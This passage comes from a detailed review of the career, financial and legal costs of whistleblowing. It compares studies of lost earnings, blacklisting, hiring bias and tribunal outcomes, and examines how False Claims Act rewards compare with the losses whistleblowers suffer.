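Comparing whistleblowers with their colleagues can underestimate the losses caused by reporting. A fraud suit can damage the company, and colleagues may then lose bonuses or jobs as a result of the report. Subtracting the colleagues' losses from the whistleblower's removes the whistleblower's share of that damage from the estimate.

Dey and colleagues also point out that they could not tell whether the whistleblowers' coworkers had known about the fraud, or whether they differed from the whistleblowers in personality. If people who sue are quicker to quarrel with managers, and would have fallen behind anyway, the estimate of how much suing hurt their careers is too high.

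Most of these problems, along with the reliance on people with online profiles, make the loss look smaller than it was. The estimate of 7 to 9 per cent is therefore probably low for people who bring such suits.

### Divorce and legal trouble

To look for damage outside work, Dey and colleagues searched for divorces, criminal records and traffic violations among the same 86 pairs. Earlier interview studies had given them reason to expect such damage. The Horuragi Foundation, a South Korean group that protects whistleblowers, interviewed 42 of them for a 2013 report, and several described divorces. Dey and colleagues included traffic violations because earlier research had linked stress to accidents and bad driving.

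The researchers found no meaningful difference between whistleblowers and colleagues on any of the three outcomes, but the divorce records are too incomplete to support a firm conclusion. Some American states do not make divorce filings public, which cut the number of usable observations by more than half. Among the full 1,168 whistleblowers, the researchers found divorces for only about 2 per cent (about 25 people) in the ten years before the lawsuit and 0.5 per cent (about six people) in the ten years after. Divorce is far more common than that among American adults, so the search must have missed most divorces.

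The result makes it unlikely that whistleblowing leads to a large increase in arrests or driving offences, but it provides very little evidence about marriages. Kenny and colleagues heard in their interviews about marriages that broke down under the strain, but they did not count them.

### Whistleblowers who had lost their old role

Kenny and colleagues asked whistleblowers directly what they earned, in a survey they ran between March and June 2018. Most respondents lived in the United States or Britain, and many had worked in government, health care or the military. They had spoken up between six months and ten years earlier.

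The average of three and a half years out of work covers only respondents who had been unemployed at some point. The average across all respondents was about two years, which implies that a little over half had been unemployed. Dey and colleagues' figure of 1.1 years is best compared with the two-year average, because it also includes people who went straight from one job to another.

Sixty people gave their earnings from before the disclosure and at the time of the survey. Forty were earning less, nine the same and 11 more. Those 40 are two thirds of the people who answered, though Kenny and colleagues sometimes describe them as two thirds of their respondents. The other 32 respondents gave no figures, so the share of the full group who lost income could be anywhere from 43 per cent, if none of the 32 did, to 78 per cent, if all of them did.

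The size of the loss is less certain. Kenny and colleagues write that earnings fell by 67 per cent on average, which is also the percentage of people whose earnings fell. The two figures could match by coincidence, but the average cannot apply to all 60 people. Only 40 of them lost earnings, and even if all 40 had lost their entire income, the gains of the 11 whose pay rose would bring the average loss below 67 per cent.

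The figure might be the average among the 40 who lost income, in which case the average fall for all 60 would be at most 45 per cent. It might also be the fall in the group's combined pay, if the highest earners lost the most, or it might be a misprint. The count of 40 out of 60 is safer to rely on.

Half of those who answered a question about retirement benefits had also lost at least some of them, though too few answered to work out how much. At least one respondent had cashed in a pension to pay living expenses. Twenty-nine people had tried to retrain or gain further qualifications, and four had retired early instead.

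Angela, an interviewee aged 53, had no job and had moved in with her parents. Another interviewee, Thomas, described using up his savings while failing to find work. *The Costs and Labour of Whistleblowing* points out that the demands of a case leave people with less time and money to build a new livelihood, which may help to explain slow recoveries.

Selection bias probably led Kenny and colleagues to overstate the typical losses, as it usually does in samples of this kind. It is possible that their results instead understate the losses, as they suggest, because people in touch with advocacy groups have more support than other whistleblowers.

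### Why the two studies differ

| | Dey and colleagues | Kenny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | Employees who brought False Claims Act suits | Whistleblowers no longer in their old role |
| How the researchers found them | Court records, then online career profiles | Advocacy groups, contacts and referrals |
| Dismissed | 505 of 897 (56%) | 58 of 92 (63%) |
| Average time out of work | 1.1 years | About 2 years |
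| Later work or pay | 58% in an equal or better job | 40 of 60 earning less, 11 earning more |
| Measure of income | Neighbourhood median, against a colleague's | Own account of pay before and after |

Differences in recruitment probably explain much of the gap in later work. Nearly everyone in both groups had lost or left their old job, so the gap reflects what happened afterwards. Researchers who search career profiles are more likely to find whistleblowers who are working again, while those who recruit through an advocacy group are more likely to reach people who still need its help. If recovery varies widely between whistleblowers, these two methods will produce different results even with perfect measurement.

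Whistleblowers' chances of finding similar work also depend on their field. A manager at a large company can usually take the same skills to a competitor, but a military officer or intelligence analyst may have only one possible employer in the country. Kenny and colleagues' survey included many people from such fields. Most respondents who answered its question about blacklisting said they had been blacklisted.

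Researchers also look at whistleblowers' careers at different times. The latest jobs in Dey and colleagues' profiles came about eight years after the old ones ended, while some of Kenny and colleagues' respondents were in their first year. The University of Galway's account of James Shelton's career shows how much this timing can change the result.

Securency, a banknote company owned by Australia's central bank, hired Shelton in 2007 to run its business development. Within months he came across evidence that senior staff were bribing foreign officials. He gave it to a regulator and heard nothing for five months. The company dismissed him soon after he asked for an update. Shelton then went to journalists, whose reporting helped bring about Australia's first charges for conspiring to bribe foreign officials.

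Shelton's own career took longer to recover. After an unsuccessful search for work, he spent six months in Cambodia. He came back to help the journalists, and an accounting firm gave him part-time work on investigations, but several employers turned him down and he still could not find a full-time job. He came to believe his career in finance was over and began applying for jobs outside it, relying on earlier qualifications in marketing and international relations. A university eventually hired him as a senior manager for international relations. By autumn 2018 he had moved to a government innovation agency in the state of Victoria.

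Shelton lacked steady work during the first few years, but his online profile in late 2018 listed a responsible government job in a different field. Researchers would therefore have recorded different outcomes for him depending on when they checked, and neither outcome would have shown what he might have earned if he had kept quiet.

The Galway researchers chose their cases to show what had helped people rebuild, so we can't infer from Shelton's eventual success how often others manage the same. The case does suggest that someone with a good job eight years later can have lost pay for several years first. Many of the 58 per cent in Dey and colleagues' study who ended up in equal or better jobs may have a similar history.

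The two studies suggest that an employee who reports fraud, loses the job and goes to court could realistically spend a year or two out of work, and that most people who stay visible in the job market eventually find a comparable position. Their average income probably stays more than 9 per cent below what it would have been, because the neighbourhood measure misses so much of the loss. Some never recover, but neither study shows how many.

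### People who kept their jobs

Whistleblowers who stay with their employer are largely absent from both studies. Some of them lose years of their careers without being unemployed. Annie Norman, a Scottish nurse, raised concerns about understaffing in 2010. Her employer, NHS Highland, moved her between posts nine times in six and a half years, and she did not get a permanent position until 2018. Kim Holt, a children's doctor in London, spent four years on leave, most of it paid, after she and three colleagues warned that their clinic was unsafe. She returned in 2011 and has since been promoted several times.

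Dennis Gentilin lost very little by blowing the whistle. As a junior trader at National Australia Bank, he helped expose hidden trading losses that cost the bank $360 million. The four traders responsible went to prison, and many others connected with the affair left the bank. Gentilin stayed for another twelve years and rose to senior roles. The bank's chairman wrote the foreword to his book about the causes of ethical failure.

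## Blacklisting and refusal to hire

Blacklisting can prevent whistleblowers who lose their jobs from finding new ones. It could explain some of the long spells without work among the people Kenny and colleagues surveyed. It is hard to prove, because employers rarely tell rejected applicants the real reason.

### Other explanations for a rejection

Suppose a company dismisses an engineer who reported falsified test results. Over the next year she applies for 40 jobs and gets no offers. Blacklisting is one of several possible explanations.

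An engineer who reported wrongdoing may get a poor reference from her old manager, who tells callers that she was slow and difficult without mentioning the report. If the manager does this to punish her, it is retaliation by the old employer. The new employer rejects her because it believes she is a weak engineer, not because she is a whistleblower. Many American employers now confirm only dates of employment when asked for a reference, according to *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment* (Hersch and Viscusi, 2026). That policy limits the damage an official reference can do, but a manager can still criticize her in a private phone call.

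A year out of work may also count against a whistleblower, since employers can take a long gap as a sign that something is wrong. In a 2016 experiment by Hersch and Shinall, applicants who volunteered a family reason for a gap had better hiring outcomes than those who left it unexplained. A whistleblower has a harder choice about whether to explain the gap, because an honest explanation would reveal that she reported wrongdoing.

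An employer may also sincerely doubt that a whistleblower suits the job, perhaps because she has spent 20 years on aircraft parts and the vacancy is in medical devices. But "fit" is a vague reason. A manager who worries that she wouldn't be a team player may be thinking of her report, and may not admit it even in private. The test is whether the employer would have hired the same person, with the same record and the same gap in employment, if she had never reported anything.

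Some of these explanations are easier to check than others. The engineer can ask a friend to call her old employer for a reference and write down what the manager says. If the company laid off other engineers when it dismissed her, their job searches would show how much a year's gap hurts an engineer's chances of being hired. An employer who withdraws an offer the day after calling the old company probably learned something on the call, but it could have been a lie about her work. Only a blacklist, a message or a witness can directly show that she was rejected because of her report.

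To measure how often employers reject whistleblowers, researchers would ideally send employers pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the applicant had reported wrongdoing, and count the callbacks. Agan and Starr used this method, called a correspondence study, in 2018 to show that a criminal record reduces callbacks. Hersch and Viscusi ruled it out for studying misconduct investigations because hardly anyone would mention one in a job application. It might work better for whistleblowing, since a cover letter could plausibly give a report of fraud as the reason for leaving the last job. The experiments so far have instead asked people to judge imaginary candidates.

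### How accountants judged a candidate who had reported

*Stuck between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Braun, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct test. Accounting professionals evaluated a job candidate before and after learning about the candidate's whistleblowing history. The researchers used four versions of that history to see how each changed the evaluations and which one the professionals minded most.

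The participants became less willing to recommend a strong candidate once they knew about the whistleblowing. However, they viewed least favourably a candidate who had discovered wrongdoing and had not reported it even inside the company. When a superior had ignored an internal report, they preferred the candidate who then went outside the organisation to the one who let the matter drop.

The accountants seem to have respected reporting but felt uneasy about hiring someone who had done it, though they did not prefer people who keep quiet.

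But the comparison with the silent candidate is misleading for a person deciding whether to report. Employers almost never find out that an applicant once saw a fraud and said nothing, so they judge that person like any other applicant. The known whistleblower therefore competes mainly against people with no known history, and the fall in the accountants' ratings suggests that the whistleblower would be at a disadvantage.

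The ratings may have fallen because participants were wary of whistleblowing itself, or of any applicant who mentions serious trouble at a previous job. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the two. Accountants also know that their profession expects them to act on fraud, so they may have rated the whistleblower higher than they would when filling a real vacancy on their own team.

Also, a candidate with a lower rating loses the job only if someone else then ranks higher. A strong candidate might still be hired over weak competitors, but a slight doubt could decide between candidates who are nearly equal. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure puts some professionals off, but we can't estimate from it how many jobs whistleblowers lose this way.

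The effect also depends on whether a prospective employer finds out about the whistleblowing. An employee who reported internally, left quietly and never appeared in the press may be able to say nothing about it, but someone whose name is on a public lawsuit has much less choice.

### When the employer investigates the whistleblower

Some employers respond to a report by investigating the person who made it, perhaps for copying confidential files or an old expense claim. Hersch and Viscusi measured how an investigation affects an applicant's chances when the next employer hears about it. Their imaginary applicants had been accused of misconduct, and whistleblowing was not mentioned, so the results apply most directly to whistleblowers who have been investigated themselves.

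The researchers recruited 3,568 American adults, nearly all of them employed, from an online panel in July 2024. Each participant imagined a vacancy in their own workgroup with many qualified applicants. The organisation required applicants to say whether a previous employer had investigated them for misconduct in the last three years, and how the investigation ended. Participants then used a slider to show how strongly they opposed calling the applicant back, from 0 ("definitely not oppose") to 100 ("definitely oppose"). The researchers did not tell them what the alleged misconduct was.

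Half the participants read about misconduct in general and half about sexual harassment. Within each half, some people rated all four kinds of applicant and others rated only one. The average ratings for general misconduct were as follows.

| Applicant's record | Rated all four, consistent answers only | Rated all four, everyone | Rated one applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allegations | 4.1 | 16.5 | 12.9 |
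| Fully cleared | 12.1 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Insufficient evidence, no discipline | 40.0 | 41.6 | 52.5 |
| Suspended without pay | 82.7 | 72.3 | 76.1 |

The column of consistent answers is the paper's main result. It leaves out 148 people who objected more to an applicant with no allegations than to one whose employer had suspended them. These people had most likely read the scale backwards. The other two columns include such mistakes, which pull the averages towards the middle and probably make the differences between applicants look smaller than they were.

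In all three columns, opposition to a fully cleared applicant was 5 to 10 points higher than to an applicant with no allegations. A finding of insufficient evidence also raised opposition in all three, by 25 to 40 points, although a court would dismiss a charge for that reason. For sexual harassment, the consistent answers averaged 3.2 for no allegations, 16.2 for a cleared applicant and 49.9 for insufficient evidence.

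Over half the participants had some role in hiring. In the general misconduct version, those with a hiring role who gave consistent answers were harder on cleared applicants than people with no such role (14.1 against 9.3). They were also harder on applicants with an insufficient-evidence finding (42.4 against 36.9).

These ratings probably exaggerate how much an investigation would matter in a real application. The participants knew only that the applicants were qualified and what had happened in the investigation, while a recruiter would also consider a CV, an interview and references. Few employers currently require this kind of disclosure, and an average of 12 out of 100 is still mild opposition. But a recruiter with many qualified applicants can easily avoid even a small doubt by calling someone else.

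This implies that an employer can hurt a whistleblower's prospects just by opening an investigation and letting people know, even if the investigation finds nothing against them. Investigations often end without proof. In 2024 data from large employers that Hersch and Viscusi cite, investigators substantiated 43 per cent of the issues they examined.

Confidentiality can make this worse, because witnesses know whom the company is investigating and why, but the company doesn't tell them the outcome. A witness who gossips about the accusation to a friend at another firm therefore can't say whether the employee was cleared. The employee usually can't appeal against the finding or publish it, and if the employer imposes no penalty, there may be nothing to challenge in court.

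Disclosure forms can hurt a whistleblower's chances of being hired even when nobody passes on rumors. In February 2026, the University of California, Santa Barbara advertised for a dean and required finalists to say whether they had left a job during an investigation into alleged misconduct. A whistleblower who resigned during a retaliatory investigation would have to answer yes.

Hersch and Viscusi suggest that employers let applicants volunteer such a history and explain it. That would help someone who can show that the accusation was a mistake. But a whistleblower would have to say that the investigation was retaliation for a report, and would then face the reluctance that Braun and colleagues found among accountants. Neither experiment tested an applicant who had both reported wrongdoing and been investigated, so we don't know whether the explanation would help more than it hurt.

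The results also help explain why the people whom whistleblowers accuse fight back so hard. Even an innocent manager has good reason to fear an investigation, since some future employers may remain suspicious despite the manager being fully cleared.

### What whistleblowers say about blacklisting

Kenny and colleagues asked whistleblowers who had lost or left their old role whether their industry had blacklisted them. Of the 92 people in the survey, 77 answered. According to the published results, 63.6 per cent were "formally" blacklisted, meaning they had seen written proof, 20.8 per cent were "informally" blacklisted, meaning they had verbal proof, and 28.6 per cent were not blacklisted.

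Those figures add up to 113 per cent. They represent 49, 16 and 22 answers, a total of 87 from 77 respondents. The simplest explanation is that ten people had both written and verbal proof and gave both answers. In that case, 39 had only written proof and six had only verbal proof, so 55 of the 77 respondents (71 per cent) said that employers had blacklisted them.

Fifteen of the 92 respondents skipped the question, so the share among all respondents could be anywhere from 60 to 76 per cent.

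The split between written and verbal proof is harder to believe than the total of 71 per cent. Written proof is three times as common, yet someone who wants to warn other employers about a whistleblower has good reason to do it by phone. The labels may have been switched by accident, which would not change the total, or respondents may have counted weak evidence as proof, such as a suspiciously worded rejection email.

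Kenny and colleagues also use "formal" in two senses. When they explain blacklisting, the formal kind is an actual list of banned workers, but in their survey results "formal" means that there is written proof of any kind. An email in which a former boss warns a recruiter about one person would count as written proof, even if no list existed. The 63.6 per cent figure therefore does not show what share of these whistleblowers, or of whistleblowers in general, were on a blacklist.

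The 71 per cent figure doesn't measure how common blacklisting is among whistleblowers in general, because the survey left out everyone who kept their old role. The figure also relies on respondents' own accounts of the proof. A person who has applied for jobs for three years without success may read hostility into a rejection that had an ordinary cause.

Dey and colleagues didn't measure blacklisting, but just over half of the whistleblowers they found online went straight into an equal or better job, which would be hard if their whole industry had shut them out. Some of the third or so who changed industry may have had to, while others may have been glad to leave.

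Still, 55 people say they have seen or heard proof of blacklisting, too many to dismiss as imagining it. The survey makes it likely that blacklisting is common among whistleblowers who are still struggling years later.

### Lists that came to light

In 2009, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, discovered a blacklist of more than 3,200 workers in British construction who had been involved in union activity or whistleblowing. The Consulting Association had created the list, with contributions from the Metropolitan Police. Many of the people on it could not get work for years. After long legal battles, in which unions supported the workers, construction companies paid more than £5.6 million in settlements. This account comes mainly from *Job Applicants*, a campaign page by Protect, the British whistleblowing charity formerly called Public Concern at Work.

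Alan Wainwright, a manager in the construction industry, had objected to firms keeping a log of employees' union activities. His employer dismissed him, and he said he then applied for more than 150 jobs in 18 months without success. He and other workers sued 30 employers, including Balfour Beatty and Carillion, in the High Court for refusing to hire them. Nearly all the claims were settled.

The case shows that competing companies can share a blacklist and keep applicants off their sites for years. It is weaker evidence about whistleblowers, because Protect doesn't say how many of the 3,200 had reported wrongdoing and how many were union activists. The list was also secret until a regulator found it. In an industry where no list has been found, an applicant may have only a long run of rejections as evidence, and 150 rejections could look much the same whether the cause was a blacklist, a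 bad reference or a shortage of jobs.

Hollywood studios used a more famous blacklist against people with suspected communist ties. In their 2010 paper *Stained Red*, Pontikes, Negro and Rao studied its effects between 1945 and 1960. According to Hersch and Viscusi's summary, the blacklist harmed the employment of the writers, actors and directors on it, and of associates who were not on it.

The studios were punishing political ties, so the study can't be used to estimate how often employers reject whistleblowers. But it adds the idea that suspicion can spread to people who have done nothing to attract it. In 2025, Kim, Byun and Raffiee found something similar in Congress, where a scandal involving a member led to turnover among that member's staff and changed their later job prospects.

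If the same happens around whistleblowers, their friends at work have a practical reason to keep their distance, whatever they think of the report. It would be another reason why comparing whistleblowers with their coworkers, as Dey and colleagues did, can understate the loss.

### The law on rejected applicants

Laws against retaliation mostly deal with employers who punish their own workers. In both the United States and Britain, this leaves a large gap in protection for job applicants.

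In *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply*, Eisenstadt and Pacella (2018) examined four American federal laws that protect whistleblowers. Only the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal government jobs, protected people from being rejected by a new employer over an earlier report. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act (corporate fraud), the Dodd–Frank Act (finance) and the False Claims Act lacked this protection.

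American civil rights laws protect job applicants much more than whistleblower laws do. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act all cover applicants expressly. An accountant whom a company rejects for having complained of sex discrimination in her last job has a claim under Title VII, but one rejected for having reported that his last employer was inflating its profits may have no claim under the whistleblower laws.

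Courts have not always agreed on whether whistleblower laws protect job applicants. Eisenstadt and Pacella want Congress to settle the matter by copying Title VII's language into each law. In a 2018 article from Temple University, Eisenstadt called the proposal "remarkably simple", since it mostly requires adding the words "and job applicants". Judges could then rely on decades of earlier rulings about what those words mean.

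Britain has a similar gap. If an employer rejects an applicant for whistleblowing in a previous job, the applicant is unlikely to have any remedy in an employment tribunal, according to Protect. The Equality Act 2010 protects job applicants only from discrimination based on protected characteristics such as sex or race. A separate law forbids blacklisting for trade union membership. So if a construction firm rejected one applicant for belonging to a union and another for reporting a safety breach, only the first rejection would clearly be illegal.

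The National Health Service (NHS) is the one narrow exception. Since 2018, the law has barred NHS employers from rejecting applicants, or treating them less favourably than others, because they appear to be whistleblowers. A tribunal can also recommend steps to reduce the harm the employer has done. These rules give some protection to a nurse who reports unsafe staffing at one hospital and applies to another NHS hospital, but none to a care worker who reports neglect and applies to a private care home.

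Protect wants the right to cover applicants in every sector, though it concedes that whistleblowers need more than extra legal rights. A rejected applicant would still have to show why the employer turned them down, which would often be difficult for the same reasons that blacklisting is hard to study. But a claim would at least let a tribunal question the employer and look at its emails.

The gap in the law also leaves researchers with less evidence. People who have no legal claim against a prospective employer have little reason to sue, so court records will contain few cases of blacklisting, however common it is.

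## Legal costs, time and financial rewards

Whistleblowers who lose their pay often take on new expenses at the same time, mainly legal fees. Some later receive a settlement, damages or, under certain American laws, a share of the money the government recovers. A few end up far richer than if they had kept quiet. Most people who sue or bring a claim get nothing, and they may wait years for the outcome.

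### Legal fees and other bills

Kenny and colleagues also asked their 92 survey respondents how much they had spent on legal proceedings, and 40 gave an estimate.

| Total legal spending | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under £1,000 | 5 | 13% |
| £1,000–10,000 | 12 | 30% |
| £10,000–100,000 | 13 | 32% |
| £100,000–1 million | 8 | 20% |
| Over £1 million | 2 | 5% |

Of the people who gave a figure for their legal costs, a quarter spent more than £100,000 and more than four in ten spent less than £10,000. Some of the 52 who gave no figure may have had no legal costs, so large bills are probably less common in the full group than in the table.

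Whistleblowers' legal costs depend partly on whether they get help with lawyers' fees. Of 48 people who answered a question about such help, 21 had received some. Lawyers waived all or part of the fee for 14 of them, a union paid for four, and a non-profit organisation helped three. One interviewee, Frank, recalled a lawyer asking for $20,000 to take the case, plus $500 an hour. Four respondents also had to repay court costs, averaging £15,000.

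Other expenses were smaller. People who retrained spent £16,035 on average, excluding one very large figure. Health care related to the disclosure cost an average of £1,126 a year for physical health and £1,036 for mental health. Paying both averages for five years would cost almost £11,000. Respondents also paid for travel to advocacy groups and support meetings, most often about £2,000 in total.

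Only three of the 58 whistleblowers Kenny and colleagues interviewed said they had no problems with the cost of speaking up. Two of those three had reached retirement age and were financially comfortable.

### Unpaid hours

Sixty-one people in the survey estimated how many hours they had spent working on their disclosure. Two had spent under 100 hours, 35 between 100 and 1,000, 22 between 1,000 and 10,000, and two more than 10,000. About 40 per cent had spent more than 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. Four people said the case had taken up as much time as a full-time job, and another six had given it at least one full day a week.

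These estimates are rough because people were recalling work they had done over several years. The time is also hard to price. At £15 an hour, 1,000 hours would be worth £15,000, but for someone out of work, adding this to the lost salary would partly count the same loss twice. Kenny and colleagues list time separately and don't appear to include it in their total.

### Why the average total misleads

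Kenny and colleagues put the average cost of disclosure at £216,987 a person, including lost earnings and new expenses. Only 39 of the 92 respondents (42 per cent) reported costs above £100,000, so the median cost was less than half the average.

A few very large losses pull the average up. Eighteen of the 92 respondents lost more than £500,000, including four who lost more than £1 million. Together, these 18 must have lost at least £11 million, over half of the roughly £20 million total.

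People whose pay had fallen bore nearly all of that £20 million. Those who reported lost earnings had average costs of £483,654. If these were the same 40 people whose earnings had dropped by the time of the survey, they account for about 97 per cent of the total, and the other 52 had average costs of about £12,000.

But those 52 include the 32 people who gave no earnings figures, and some of them had probably lost pay too. Kenny and colleagues seem to have counted their lost earnings as zero, which would make the average too low for this sample. The total also leaves out any income respondents would lose after the survey.

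Among whistleblowers who lost or left their role, more than half reported costs below £100,000 and one in five reported costs above £500,000. These figures are a better summary than the average, which is still too high for whistleblowers in general.

### Claims in British tribunals

A British whistleblower who wants compensation for retaliation usually has to contact Acas, the public conciliation service, to see whether the employer will settle. If there is no settlement, the whistleblower can bring a claim to an employment tribunal, generally within three months less one day of the retaliation. The employer has 28 days to respond. The tribunal then holds a preliminary hearing to define the issues and set a timetable, followed by a final hearing.

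Tribunals can award compensation for lost earnings, pension and benefits, as well as for injury to feelings. The law sets no upper limit in whistleblowing cases. Grant Thornton cites examples of large awards, from £100,000 to more than £1 million, but these don't show what a successful claimant usually gets.

Published success rates vary widely. Grant Thornton classed 38 per cent of whistleblowing claims that closed between April 2014 and March 2021 as favourable to the worker, compared with 42 per cent of employment claims of all kinds. Other sources in its review report that between 3 and 21 per cent of claimants win redress after the full tribunal process. Paterson's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, a law firm's summary of the same research, reports that about 4 per cent of claims succeed.

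These figures could all be right. Suppose, for example, that 100 people bring claims. Thirty-four settle, 46 give up or fail before a final hearing, and 20 reach one, of whom four win. The success rate is then 4 per cent of all claims, 20 per cent of final hearings, or 38 per cent of all claims if settlements count as successes. Such differences in how success rates are calculated probably explain much of the disagreement.

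A settlement may also be worth less than the whistleblower lost. The people Kenny and colleagues interviewed said financial pressure pushed whistleblowers and their lawyers towards settling. Some were later disappointed that the employer neither admitted wrongdoing nor apologised. Even winning at a tribunal may not make up the loss. One successful claimant told Grant Thornton they were still worse off financially than if they had never raised their concerns.

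Claimants can also expect a long wait. According to the official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), employment tribunals received 14,000 claims from individuals between April and June 2026 and closed only 6,100. By the end of June, 70,000 individual claims were open, 51 per cent more than a year earlier. At that pace, the tribunals would need almost three years to clear the existing claims.

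These figures cover all employment claims, so they are only a rough guide to whistleblowing cases. Many claims settle early, but a complicated whistleblowing case may take longer than most. *Employment Tribunal Backlog Continues to Grow*, an article by the law firm Nockolds, says many people expect the Employment Rights Act 2025 to increase claims and lengthen the delays.

Bringing a claim can be inexpensive. Tribunals have charged no fees since 2017, and one whistleblower who appeared without a lawyer told Grant Thornton that the case had no direct financial cost. But claimants who want a lawyer can't get legal aid unless they also allege discrimination. Another interviewee's insurer wouldn't consider covering the case without an assessment of its merits. The assessment was expensive, and nobody could do it properly until the employer had finished its delayed grievance process.

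The APPG for Whistleblowing, a cross-party group in the British Parliament, concluded in 2019 that litigation costs too much for most people and that employers know this and exploit it. Most of its 336 survey respondents were dissatisfied with the existing system, so their responses can't be used to estimate how often employers do this. One proposal from the survey was to cap both sides' legal spending at what the whistleblower could afford.

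### What successful drug-fraud whistleblowers received

Whistleblowers can receive much larger sums under the US False Claims Act than British tribunals usually award. If the Department of Justice joins a suit after investigating it, the whistleblower can receive 15 to 25 per cent of any money recovered. Whistleblowers who continue alone can receive up to 30 per cent, but they rarely recover much.

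Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 whistleblowers who had won suits against drug manufacturers. With help from the Department of Justice, they identified 17 suits that settled between January 2001 and March 2009 for between $10 million and $1.4 billion, and traced 42 whistleblowers. Of the 26 interviewed, 22 had worked for the company they accused and four were outsiders.

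All 26 received a share. After lawyers' fees and taxes, the amounts ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Five received less than $1 million, 13 received between $1 million and $5 million, seven received more than $5 million, and one gave no net figure.

The suits took 4.9 years on average from filing to closure, and the longest took nine. Fourteen of the 22 employees took an active part in the investigation, for example by copying documents or wearing a recording device to meetings. One whistleblower spent about 30 hours a week on the case during the first few years.

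At least eight of the 22 employees described devastating financial losses. One of them could not find work, sold two houses, lost the family's cars to repossession and used up a retirement account. Thirteen whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems, and six reported divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. Only two of the employees still worked in the drug industry after the settlement, while none of the four outsiders had changed jobs.

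Most of the 26 thought their share was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers, and the general view was that the money had not been worth what they had gone through. But 22 still felt that what they had done was important for ethical, psychological or spiritual reasons.

The median award of $3 million equals 40 years' pay for someone earning $75,000 a year, so many of these whistleblowers had probably gained financially over a lifetime. But the money came after years without a secure income, and it couldn't restore their old profession or undo the strain on their families, which may help explain why they were dissatisfied. Employees and outsiders also receive awards on the same legal terms, although Kesselheim and colleagues found that the employees had usually contributed more to the investigation and suffered more for it.

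All of these whistleblowers had brought suits that the government joined and that ended in a recovery. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge that people whose suits failed may have had worse experiences. Those people would have had no award to pay off their debts.

### Comparing the average loss with the average reward

Dey and colleagues studied False Claims Act suits more broadly and concluded that rewards largely make up for lost income. They compared a loss of up to $6,500 a year with an expected reward of about $140,000, an average that includes failed suits.

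To compare a yearly loss with a single payment, we need to convert the future losses into today's money. Economists do this by discounting, which gives less weight to money the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, $100 a year from now counts as about $97 today. The formula for the present value of a steady loss over *n* years is:

*present value = yearly loss × (1 − 1.03⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.03*

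A loss of $6,500 a year comes to about $55,000 over ten years, $97,000 over 20 and $127,000 over 30. On these figures, a reward of $140,000 would cover the loss even for someone 30 years from retirement.

The advantage disappears after accounting for delay and legal fees. The average wait of four years reduces the present value of $140,000 to about $124,000. Dey and colleagues also did not deduct lawyers' fees. If a lawyer took a third of the reward, the whistleblower would have about $83,000 in present value before tax, enough to cover ten years of lost income but not 20.

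The estimated loss is also probably too low, because the neighbourhood measure leaves out much of the pay lost between jobs, which could exceed $80,000. Adding that to the ten-year loss gives about $135,000, although the two figures may overlap slightly.

However, the estimate of the reward may also be far too low. Dey and colleagues multiplied an 18.5 per cent chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20 per cent share for the whistleblower. But the $3.8 million seems to be an average across all courts and years, including those with no settlements. If so, it already reflects the chance of getting nothing, and multiplying by 18.5 per cent counts that chance twice.

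The study's totals support this reading. The 5,138 suits produced $18.3 billion in settlements, or about $3.6 million per suit filed, including those that did not settle. A 20 per cent share would be about $712,000 per suit, or roughly $536,000 per whistleblower, because some suits had more than one. Even after a lawyer's one-third fee and a four-year wait, that would be worth about $317,000 today, well above the estimated 30-year loss.

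### How unevenly the rewards are spread

Few whistleblowers receive anything close to the average reward. About 73 per cent of the employees whose court documents Dey and colleagues obtained had brought suits that ended without a settlement, so the median reward was zero. Even if rewards cover losses on average, most employees who sue receive no reward to offset their lost income.

The amounts also vary enormously among those who win. Three of the paper's examples show how far apart the results can be.

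James Hicks, who reported hidden discounts at PeopleSoft, brought a suit that settled for $98.5 million in October 2006, nearly seven years after the company dismissed him. A share of 15 to 25 per cent would have given him about $15 million to $25 million before fees.

Betty Bill accused a road-building contractor, Curran, of inflating its bills to the government. According to her complaint, the company harassed her until she had to leave. Her suit settled for $500,000 after four years. A share of 15 to 25 percent would give her between $75,000 and $125,000, which might not replace two years' pay after a lawyer's fee.

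Robert Thom reported that employees at Pacifica Services were misusing government property. He said the company harassed him and forced him to resign. The Department of Justice declined to join his suit, and the paper lists no settlement.

The few people who brought more than one suit made up less than 3 per cent of the employee entries in the study but accounted for 17 per cent of the settlement money. An employee suing for the first time should therefore expect less than the overall average.

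The outcome of a whistleblower's suit depends most on whether the government joins it. Kesselheim and colleagues write that almost every suit the Department of Justice joins ends in a settlement or a judgment against the company. The department joins only about a quarter of suits, and a whistleblower may wait two years or more to learn its decision. By then, a whistleblower who lost their job for reporting may have spent their savings.

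### Reports that carry no reward

The False Claims Act rewards whistleblowers only for exposing fraud against the US government. A separate programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. An engineer who reports a dangerous design may have no claim under either, because a design can endanger many people without cheating the government or investors.

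Valuable evidence doesn't guarantee a reward either. *Caveat Medicus*, an interview study, covers clinicians who published reports of serious side effects from cancer drugs. They worked outside the drug companies, so they don't fit the usual definition of a whistleblower. Their findings later played a central part in settlements of $600 million and $300 million between manufacturers and the Department of Justice, but the clinicians received no financial reward.

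Rewards are less common outside the United States. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive does not require member states to offer them. In Britain, compensation is meant to replace what the whistleblower lost through retaliation. One whistleblower told Grant Thornton that the only possible results were losing and breaking even, and that breaking even also felt like losing.

Some British workers now report to American agencies instead. The American programmes accept whistleblowers from any country, and one of the people Grant Thornton interviewed had received a reward from an overseas regulator. This option is useful only if the wrongdoing affects American markets, investors or taxpayers.

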